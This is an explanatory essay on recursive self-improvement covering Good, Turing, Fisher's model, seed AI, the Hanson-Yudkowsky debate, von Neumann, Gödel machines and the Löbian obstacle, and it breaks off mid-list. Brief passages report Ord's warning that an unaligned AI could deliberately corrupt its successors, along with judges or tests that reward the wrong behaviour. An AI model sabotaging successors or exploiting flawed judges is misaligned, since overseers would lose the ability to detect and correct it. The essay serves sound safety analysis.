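# Recursive self-improvement, evolution, and why it matters whether AI systems can understand AI systems

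## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and those improvements increase the ability to make further improvements. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote about it in the late 1950s, before such machines existed, and it remained speculative for decades. AI systems now do part of the work. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. People there still choose which problems to work on, and Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can design and build its own successor unaided. A successor is the next AI system in a line, whether a changed copy or a newly trained model.

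The argument about how far this process could go has several steps, and people who disagree about the conclusion often disagree about different steps.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems.
2. A system that understands a design can improve it better or faster than one that relies on trial and error.
3. The gains feed back: a better AI system is also better at improving AI systems.
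4. The feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate, even though the remaining problems get harder.
5. Therefore how well AI systems understand AI systems affects both the speed of progress and the chance of keeping it safe.

The claim about understanding differs from the others in this list because the loop can run without understanding. A blind search that happened to find better search programs would also improve itself, by using those programs to continue the search. Understanding makes each cycle shorter or more productive, so the argument depends on how much it helps.

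The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. It could also let a single unaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, corrupt every system after it. To do that on purpose, a system would need some understanding of how its successor works. People or other AI systems would need much the same understanding to detect the corruption. Better understanding therefore helps with both sabotage and detection, so it matters for safety who gains it first.

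### What Good stated and what he assumed

The usual source for the argument is a short passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

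Good states that AI can do the work of improving AI, but this follows from his definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. The passage doesn't cover a machine that writes excellent code but is poor at choosing problems, which is closer to what developers have in 2026.

As Ord points out, Good only implies that the process has to repeat, with each system building another that is better than itself at building systems. Elsewhere in the paper, Good does say that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines.

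Good offers little support for acceleration beyond the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites his sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an intelligence explosion. In the paper's models, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input to research runs short. Good was less sure in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. The closest he came to giving a reason for expecting a steep rise in machine intelligence was that he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure.

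Good does not mention understanding in the 1965 passage, but he does in the 1962 essay, where he planned to educate the machine, "teach it its own construction", and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He had already remarked in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, so the builders of the first machine might not need to understand much. Together, these papers describe people who build a machine they only partly understand and then teach it how it works, which is a problem because they can teach it only what they know.

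Good's remarks on safety are the "docile enough" proviso and the 1959 paper's advice to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He does not say how anyone would check that a machine had that aim or had passed it on.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on stored numbers called weights. Developers first choose an architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and how they connect. The network can do nothing useful until developers train it. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs.

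*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train a large transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, to predict a huge body of human-generated data. They then fine-tune it in several rounds, including reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Fine-tuning has begun to use more compute than the first stage. When it is finished, developers freeze the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes collecting and cleaning the data before training, and monitoring and updating the system after release.

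The finished model still needs a scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that a model becomes an agent when it runs inside a loop that lets it act, see the results and act again, and that a bare model run once is not an agent.

People write the architecture, the training program and usually the scaffold, but not the weights, which training produces. A developer can therefore know exactly how a model was made and still have little idea how it does a particular thing.

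An AI system could take part at almost any point in this process. It can produce or select training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while its basic design stayed fixed. An AI system can also search for better architectures and training settings, or help design chips. Genewein and colleagues list all of these as weak forms of the loop that already exist. An AI system can also act as the judge that scores a model's work during training. This role calls for some caution, because a system that changes the judge also changes what counts as better. After training, an AI system can edit a scaffold, and in principle it can alter the weights directly.

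### Three kinds of understanding

These points of entry call for different knowledge. "AI that understands AI" can mean any of the following.

| Kind of understanding | What the system knows | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| How to do AI research | Which experiments are worth running, how to run them, what the results mean | Data, architectures and training methods, mostly for successors |
| How to read and change source code and scaffolds | What a program does and what an edit will do to it | Training programs and scaffolds, including its own |
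| How to read and change weights and activations | What the numbers inside a trained network compute | The model itself, without training it again from the start |

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes while it runs. Together with the weights they make up a model's internals.

Source code is the easiest of these to work with. People wrote it to be readable, which is why Chen and colleagues describe scaffold editing as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Research ability is harder to define. Anthropic separates engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, from research, which includes deciding what to try next. It finds Claude much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions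 behind unpublished human papers. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio argues that skill at tasks with checkable answers need not bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

A neural network's internals have no author to consult and no manual. Being a neural network does not by itself enable a system to understand what its weights do. I. J. Good illustrated the distinction with one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent person who could not put into words how he swam.

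Human researchers have built every generation of models so far with considerable research skill and full command of the code, but only patchy knowledge of the models' internals, so progress clearly does not require a thorough understanding of internals. Anthropic says that new ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This routine already works well, so anyone who thinks that reading internals will speed up AI progress has to show that it works better.

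Knowledge of internals becomes more important than research or coding skill when the concern is safety, because it offers a way to look inside a successor before trusting it. Research and coding skill bring successors sooner, so if AI systems become excellent at both while their internals stay obscure, new systems will arrive faster than anyone can inspect them.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

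The term has at least three common meanings, and disputes about whether recursive self-improvement has "started" are frequently disputes about which one to use.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that helps to improve itself, such as a lathe that can cut the parts for a better lathe. Cunningham and colleagues object that almost any technology in history would qualify under this definition. Ord nonetheless chooses a very inclusive definition for AI. It ranges from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes gains that soon fizzle out.

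In a more demanding sense, the term means full automation of AI research. Anthropic uses it this way, for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help.

The strongest meaning of recursive self-improvement is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

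Other writers define recursive self-improvement by its mechanism, without specifying how fast it happens. According to the history in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term, required that a system improve its capacity to improve, and not merely its performance at tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a test of whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next change. An agent that rewrites the code it uses to propose its own edits passes this test, but one that only adds notes to its memory under a fixed rule does not. Most published work falls short of open-ended self-improvement. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study what they call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed, external standard.

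Recursive self-improvement can involve many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and the computers they all use. The word "self" suggests one program rewriting itself, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly rejects that as a requirement. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and a rising share of AI-written code does not by itself show that they do.

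AI research can be fully automated without accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and each round of improvement doubles the speed at which they work. If each round also takes three times as much work as the one before, it lasts one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If each round takes only one and a half times as much work, it lasts three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the tipping point where gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, not at any particular level of intelligence. A laboratory with a fixed number of human researchers could therefore pass the tipping point before it had automated everything they do.

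An intelligence explosion is a very rapid increase in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord also studies equations with that property, but doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to literally become infinite. The equations would stop fitting reality before then, possibly after an enormous rise in capability.

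### Two uses of evolution

Evolution by natural selection requires three conditions: copies differ from one another (variation), they pass on their differences (heredity), and some differences lead to more copies than others (selection). Genes are one way to meet these conditions, but none of the three requires a living thing.

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so its history may be evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce and how quickly it can grow. In 1962, Good wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that the rest would be largely a matter of expense. In 1959 he had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind", in contrast to artificial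 selection under intelligent control. Genewein and colleagues write that human genes change slowly, so culture and the division of labour account for most of the recent rise in human abilities, whereas the basic designs of AI systems can be altered quickly and in detail.

In the other use, evolution is a process that may act on AI systems themselves. Developers copy models, change them and keep the versions that do well, and some researchers argue that this makes AI systems subject to natural selection, including for traits nobody chose. Someone could think that the history of the human brain is no guide to the pace of AI and still expect selection to shape AI systems, if the three conditions hold.

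## How understanding a design changes the search for improvements

Natural selection improves designs without any record of why they work. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that an intelligent experimenter could follow a similar procedure and get results sooner. He wanted a program that could hold a conversation like an adult, and he estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write one by hand, provided they discarded no work. He suggested writing a much simpler "child machine" instead and then educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare the two.

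Turing matched the parts of this process to parts of evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine are mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter can judge a machine without waiting to see whether it survives, and one who can "trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a change that would fix it.

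Dog breeders can pick the best puppies in each litter, but they have to wait for the right mutation to turn up. Someone who can diagnose a design's flaws can also influence which variants get made.

Turing still recommended putting a random element in a learning machine, because trying possibilities in order may mean starting with an enormous block that contains no solutions. He also expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which limits how well the teacher can diagnose faults. An experimenter can trace a fault in the child program because they wrote it, but nobody wrote what the machine learned during its education. Developers of neural networks are in the same position, since they write the training code but not the weights.

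### The odds against a blind change

Turing did not quantify the advantage of diagnosis, but a model that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 gives a way to estimate it. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) reviews Fisher's model and what biologists have learned from it.

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. The best combination of traits, the optimum, is another point at distance *d*. A mutation moves the organism a distance *s* in a random direction, and the mutation helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

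Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. The square of the new distance is d² + s² − 2ds cos θ, which is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than s/2d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle from any line you care to name. The value of cos θ is then roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability that a random change helps is therefore approximately

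**P = 1 − Φ(s√n / 2d)**

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With 100 dimensions and a starting distance of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Size of change (s) | Chance that a random change helps | Share of the distance closed by the same change aimed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 1% |
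| 0.1 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 50% |

Tiny blind changes help almost half the time, but only slightly, and large ones almost always do harm. The best compromise is a step of about 0.12, which helps about 27% of the time. If the searcher discards every failure, each try closes an average of 0.2% of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 340 tries, while an experimenter who knew the right direction could do it in one.

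The diagnosis doesn't have to be very accurate. A step of 0.5, half the distance to the optimum, is an improvement whenever it points within about 75 degrees of the optimum, and one that is 60 degrees off still closes 13% of the distance. Knowing where the fault is also helps, even without knowing how to fix it. If the whole error lies in ten of the 100 dimensions and the experimenter changes only those ten, a random step of 0.5 has about a 21% chance of helping, up from 0.6%.

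Blind search also gets slower as designs become more complex. The geneticist H. Allen Orr called this the cost of complexity, and found that the rate of adaptation in Fisher's model falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. Nichol and colleagues add that the slowdown is smaller for modular organisms, in which each mutation affects only some of the traits.

These figures are numbers of tries and don't include the time or money each try takes. If someone can run 340 tests overnight at almost no cost, a month spent on a diagnosis may not be worthwhile. Understanding is most valuable when tests are slow and expensive, such as when a new architecture's merits can be seen only after a long training run.

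### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fisher assumed a single optimum. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* points out that he also assumed a given mutation has the same effect whatever other mutations the organism carries. But real genes interact, so two mutations can each be harmful alone and useful together, and a population often cannot reach such a combination one mutation at a time. Nichol and colleagues describe an experiment on five mutations that affect the resistance of the bacterium *E. coli* to an antibiotic. Of the 120 orders in which the five can occur, only 18 increase resistance at every step. A designer who knew that the five worked well together could make them all at once. Fisher's model therefore understates the value of understanding in designs whose parts depend on one another, such as software.

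The comparison with Fisher's random mutations overstates the value of understanding for most changes to a neural network's weights, because ordinary training already finds the direction in which to change them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It does this for billions of weights at a time without any account of what they compute. Editing weights by understanding them should therefore be compared with gradient descent, which is a far better method than random mutation.

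Changes to architectures and training methods are closer to Fisher's case. Researchers have no gradient to guide choices such as whether to add a new kind of layer or drop a stage of training, so they have to guess, run the experiment and look at the result. Their guesses are not random, so the figure of 340 tries to one is an upper limit on what better understanding could add in this model, and the real advantage over a good researcher's hunches must be a lot smaller.

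Another way to improve on blind mutation is to generate more candidates and test them all. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population that has to adapt after its environment changes, and compare three ways of doing it:

- In Darwinian adaptation, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and the population changes only as the better-adapted ones multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if few of them had the right behaviour to begin with.
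- In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned.
- In agent-directed adaptation, they generate several variants of themselves as well, test them and keep the best for further learning.

If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. Extra variants always help, but with diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. Diagnosis can still produce better candidates when adding more variants helps little.

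Lo and Zhao also consider tests that measure the wrong thing. With such a test, searching harder brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. Sexual selection is a biological parallel, which Yudkowsky (2001) illustrates with an imaginary bird in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Females come to prefer bright tails because healthy males have them. Then a male is born with a mutation that makes his tail bright at the expense of his health, and he reproduces very successfully. A designer who knew why bright tails had mattered could spot the problem, but one who knew only how to make tails brighter would produce sickly birds faster than evolution does.

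### Seed AI and the recursion argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the machine took over the job of Turing's human experimenter. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote on a mailing list that he had invented the term "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. By 2001 he defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He thought the most likely outcome was a single seed AI that became superintelligent extremely quickly, and he advised people working on safety to plan for a transition lasting weeks or hours.

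Yudkowsky's argument depends on a distinction between the thing being improved and whatever is improving it. Evolution has improved organisms enormously, and some adaptations made others possible, but the process remained random variation and selection. He acknowledged a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how genes combine, but thought them very rare. Human culture has a similar limit. Knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed much the same. A seed AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, and the improved designer could then improve itself again.

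Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a blog post of 1 December 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes the post as claiming that a process that is good at developing other processes should either "flatline" or "FOOM" (his word for very rapid self-improvement) when someone applies it to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is unlikely.

Turing had described the same threshold in 1950, comparing minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but didn't claim to know.

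The recursion argument is right about a difference between AI and evolution, but it doesn't settle which side of the threshold an AI would be on. That depends on whether the gains from each redesign outweigh the growing difficulty of the next. The middle course is also more likely than Yudkowsky suggested, because a process that has to wait for experiments and computers can keep improving for a long time without taking off.

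Recursion also makes understanding more important. A seed AI that changed itself at random would have only Fisher's odds of improving, and a bad change to its ability to design would impair its judgement about the next change. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that critics had come to call the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed consistently for half a century.

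### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use each of its tools to improve the others, in private, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

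Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he demonstrated them, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He had the right idea decades early and a skilled team to pursue it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

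Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen modern software from the future. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate slowly among a large community of builders and users. He took the same view of AI, siding with the makers of Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, who believed that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, a capable system's ability comes mostly from accumulated content rather than clever architecture, so an AI that understood its own architecture perfectly would still have most of the work left to do.

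Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. In his view, the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own further improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains had transformed the world while Engelbart's team had not. Better tools helped the team, but the people designing them had the same brains as before. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the point and didn't see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

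Yudkowsky had already distinguished content from architecture in 2001. Genes contain a limited amount of information, but it is enough to wire up the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which then stores a lifetime of memories. Unlike architecture, content has no fixed limit, but the architecture determines how well a mind can acquire content. A small improvement to the architecture could therefore affect everything the system learns afterwards.

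Suppose that, in Fisher's model, the distance to the optimum is spread evenly over 100 dimensions and a researcher understands one of them perfectly. Fixing that one closes only 0.5% of the distance, while the average blind try closes 0.2%. Diagnosing and fixing all 100 would close the whole gap, and 100 blind tries would close less than a fifth of it, but the researcher has to diagnose each dimension separately. If most of the distance lies in one or two dimensions, a single diagnosis can be enough to close most of it. Hanson called this property "lumpy design" and listed it among the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the effects of lumpiness but disagreed about whether intelligence is lumpy.

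### What large trained models suggest

Large language models look like good evidence for Hanson's view that content is important, since nearly everything they can do comes from training on data that people produced. Anthropic's routine of scaling up and fixing what breaks also seems much more like thousands of small insights than one great one.

Cyc fares less well because its makers expected that people would have to write knowledge down in a form a machine could use. In practice, a fairly simple general architecture extracted the knowledge from ordinary text. This is closer to Yudkowsky's account of how a system acquires knowledge, and closer still to that of Turing, who hoped the child's brain would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The transformer also counts as a lump, since one change of architecture improved what models could learn from almost any kind of data,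 though ideas of that size have been years apart.

AlphaZero is a harder case for Hanson, since it got its content by playing against itself. But board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and nobody has shown that the same approach would work for knowledge a system can get only by observing the world. If AI systems could generate most of what they need to learn, Hanson's large community of builders and users would matter much less.

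Neither man's 2008 position matches how capable systems were developed. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand itself by design and get its power from that understanding. Developers instead produced capable models by gradient descent, and only then began asking them to help with AI research. A model that tries to improve its own design can easily read the training code, but most of what it knows is in its weights, which it understands as little as Turing expected a teacher to understand the inside of a learning machine.

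## What a system can and cannot prove or know about itself

A machine can build a complete copy of itself without examining itself. The mathematician John von Neumann explained how in lectures in 1949, later published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Improvement requires more than copying, because someone or something has to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

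Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, of a dozen or so kinds, such as girders, muscles and switches. It consists of three devices and a tape:

- A constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, sets the other two to work in turn.
- The tape holds a description of A, B and C.

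C has B make two copies of the description. A uses up one copy as it follows it to build a new A, B and C. C then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one and can repeat the process.

The machine uses its description twice, as instructions and as material to copy. The description needs to cover only the three devices, because the copier supplies the next tape. This avoids the endless regress of a description that has to include itself.

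Von Neumann preferred that a self-copying machine work from a description on tape rather than inspect its own parts, because it can find out what state a part is in only by prodding it. Prodding a working part may set off others and change the machine during the inspection, whereas reading a tape leaves it unchanged. He also thought it very likely that a machine copying itself by inspection would run into logical paradoxes, though he did not prove it. Developers copy AI models much as B, von Neumann's copying machine, copies a tape. A computer duplicates the file of weights, and nobody has to know what the weights do.

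Machine tools are more complicated than the things they make, as one might expect, since a machine has to contain a full description of its product as well as the means to follow it. Living things, however, have descended from much simpler ancestors. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make equally or more complex ones, a process that "can become explosive". He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and no agreed measure of complexity. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later supplied a measure, "generation rank", and proved that in most cases offspring rank strictly lower than their parents.

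Crossing the threshold makes improvement possible but doesn't cause it. If the tape also describes an extra device, D, a random change to that part of the tape produces a working machine with a different D, which its descendants inherit. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Nothing in the machine selects the good changes. Von Neumann asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but without a clear definition of efficiency he could give only a limited answer.

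### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which need not be very good, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.

1. The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own starting code and whatever is known about the environment. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability and a utility function, which scores expected future success after the costs of computing. The code can include its own description without circularity, much as von Neumann's machine did.
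2. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and pairs the proofs with candidate rewrites. Shorter programs get a larger share of the running time.
3. It looks for a proof of one particular statement about a candidate: **utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search**.
4. When it finds one, it checks that there is still time to act, since the statement refers to a specific moment. It then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

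The comparison in step 3 keeps the machine from accepting a small gain when it could do better by continuing to search. The value of continuing to search includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine can prove the statement only if switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The proof need not calculate the exact value of either option. For example, it may be obvious that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to install the change.

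Most useful changes are much harder to prove. If proof-writing programs use ten possible instructions, the searcher devotes about one part in 10²⁰ of its time to any particular program that is 20 instructions long. At a billion steps a second, it could take more than 3,000 years to run that program's first step. Schmidhuber's guarantee of efficiency ignores constant factors like this, although the machine can remove them if it finds a suitable proof.

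The axioms are an even greater difficulty. To prove that a new architecture would make a language model better at answering medical questions, the machine would need axioms about patients, diseases and the way people describe symptoms, and nobody has a complete set. A Gödel machine also has to pass up any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber argues that without a proof humans "cannot do much either", but developers adopted the transformer because it did well in experiments, which suggests that they can. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, replaces the proofs with tests.

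### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs has a further problem when its successor will also rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, analysed this problem in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

Suppose an agent called One controls the valves in a chemical plant. It opens a valve only after proving, in a formal system T, that opening it is safe. It then designs a faster agent, Two, which follows the same rule and uses the same system. Before switching Two on, One has to prove that everything Two does will be safe.

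One can prove from Two's code that Two opens a valve only if T proves it safe. To conclude that the valve is safe, One also needs the principle "if T proves that opening this valve is safe, then it is safe". Anyone who trusts T would accept this, but T cannot prove it for valves in general. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T already proves S. One could therefore have the principle for every valve only if T already proved every valve safe, including any that would flood the plant. When S is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

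Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves S. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Adding the principle "if T proves S, then S" gives "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L and, by the first step, S.

One could avoid the problem by working out each of Two's actions in advance and checking it, but then Two could do nothing that One couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this the Vingean principle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart.

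Simply assuming that successors reason correctly can also go badly wrong. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Its future self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

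The obstacle extends beyond agents that write formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Ways round the obstacle

Researchers say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it create successors that have it too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this from a harder problem, in which the successor must also be more intelligent than its maker.

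The simplest solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. T₀ is a standard system, and T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ makes the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless series of systems in which each can vouch for the next, which allows any number of rewrites. Each system can do this only for statements that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "the AI never destroys the world". "Someone eventually presses the button" does not qualify, because no single moment could show it to be false. An agent can avoid this restriction by giving less weight to later results, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.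 Self-trust needs some such limit, since *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems, describes another scheme, Marcello's Waterfall, that allows self-trust but is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This makes changes easier to approve, but the protected code may be what most needs improving.

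Probabilities allow a weaker kind of trust. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, the algorithm gives that statement a probability of at least 95% now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares the method to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After enough of them turn out to be right, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one before anyone has proved it.

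The algorithm uses computing resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. They also concern later stages of the same algorithm, so an agent can't use them to decide whether to trust a successor with a different design.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) looked for tiling results, which show when an agent has no reason to change itself, for agents that make decisions. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, as long as outcomes depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But this agent never has to trust a later self, because a single calculation settles everything.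 In another version, the agent makes one decision at a time, and the proof assumes that its decisions already fit together well, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". Both results bear more on stability than on improvement.

### The limit on a closed program

Another objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Mahoney (2010) on "logarithmic growth limits". The underlying argument is short. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program p runs for n steps with no outside input and produces x. Anyone could reproduce x from p and the number n alone, so apart from small terms:

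**K(x) ≤ K(p) + log₂ n**

If a closed program rewrites itself for 10²⁴ steps, the final version can contain only about 80 bits (ten bytes) more information than the original. This may seem to imply that such a program can barely improve itself.

The bound is correct, but the length of a description is a poor measure of capability. AlphaZero's self-play started from only the rules of each game and a learning program. If its random numbers come from a fixed seed, the shortest description of the trained network is no longer than the training program, the seed and the number of steps combined. By this measure, the trained system contains almost nothing that it lacked before training. But the computer has done the work of finding good moves, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. Von Neumann had already separated the two ideas. He used "complexity" to mean "the potentiality to do things",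 not how involved the object itself was.

The bound does limit how much a closed program can learn about the outside world. No amount of computing will reveal the melting point of a new alloy unless the starting program contains enough physics to derive it. This fits Robin Hanson's view that capable systems depend heavily on accumulated content. But AI systems run experiments and read data, so they aren't closed. A megabyte of measurements can add as many as eight million bits, 100,000 times as much as those 10²⁴ steps can. Even the Gödel machine has an instruction that turns observed inputs into theorems it can use in proofs.

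### The proposed introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a threshold for self-improvement modelled on von Neumann's threshold for reproduction. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation, whether or not it has any awareness. Their formal version combines three procedures:

- A simulator runs a program for at most T steps and records what happens.
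- An evaluator scores the record.
- A modifier uses the score to write a new version of the program.

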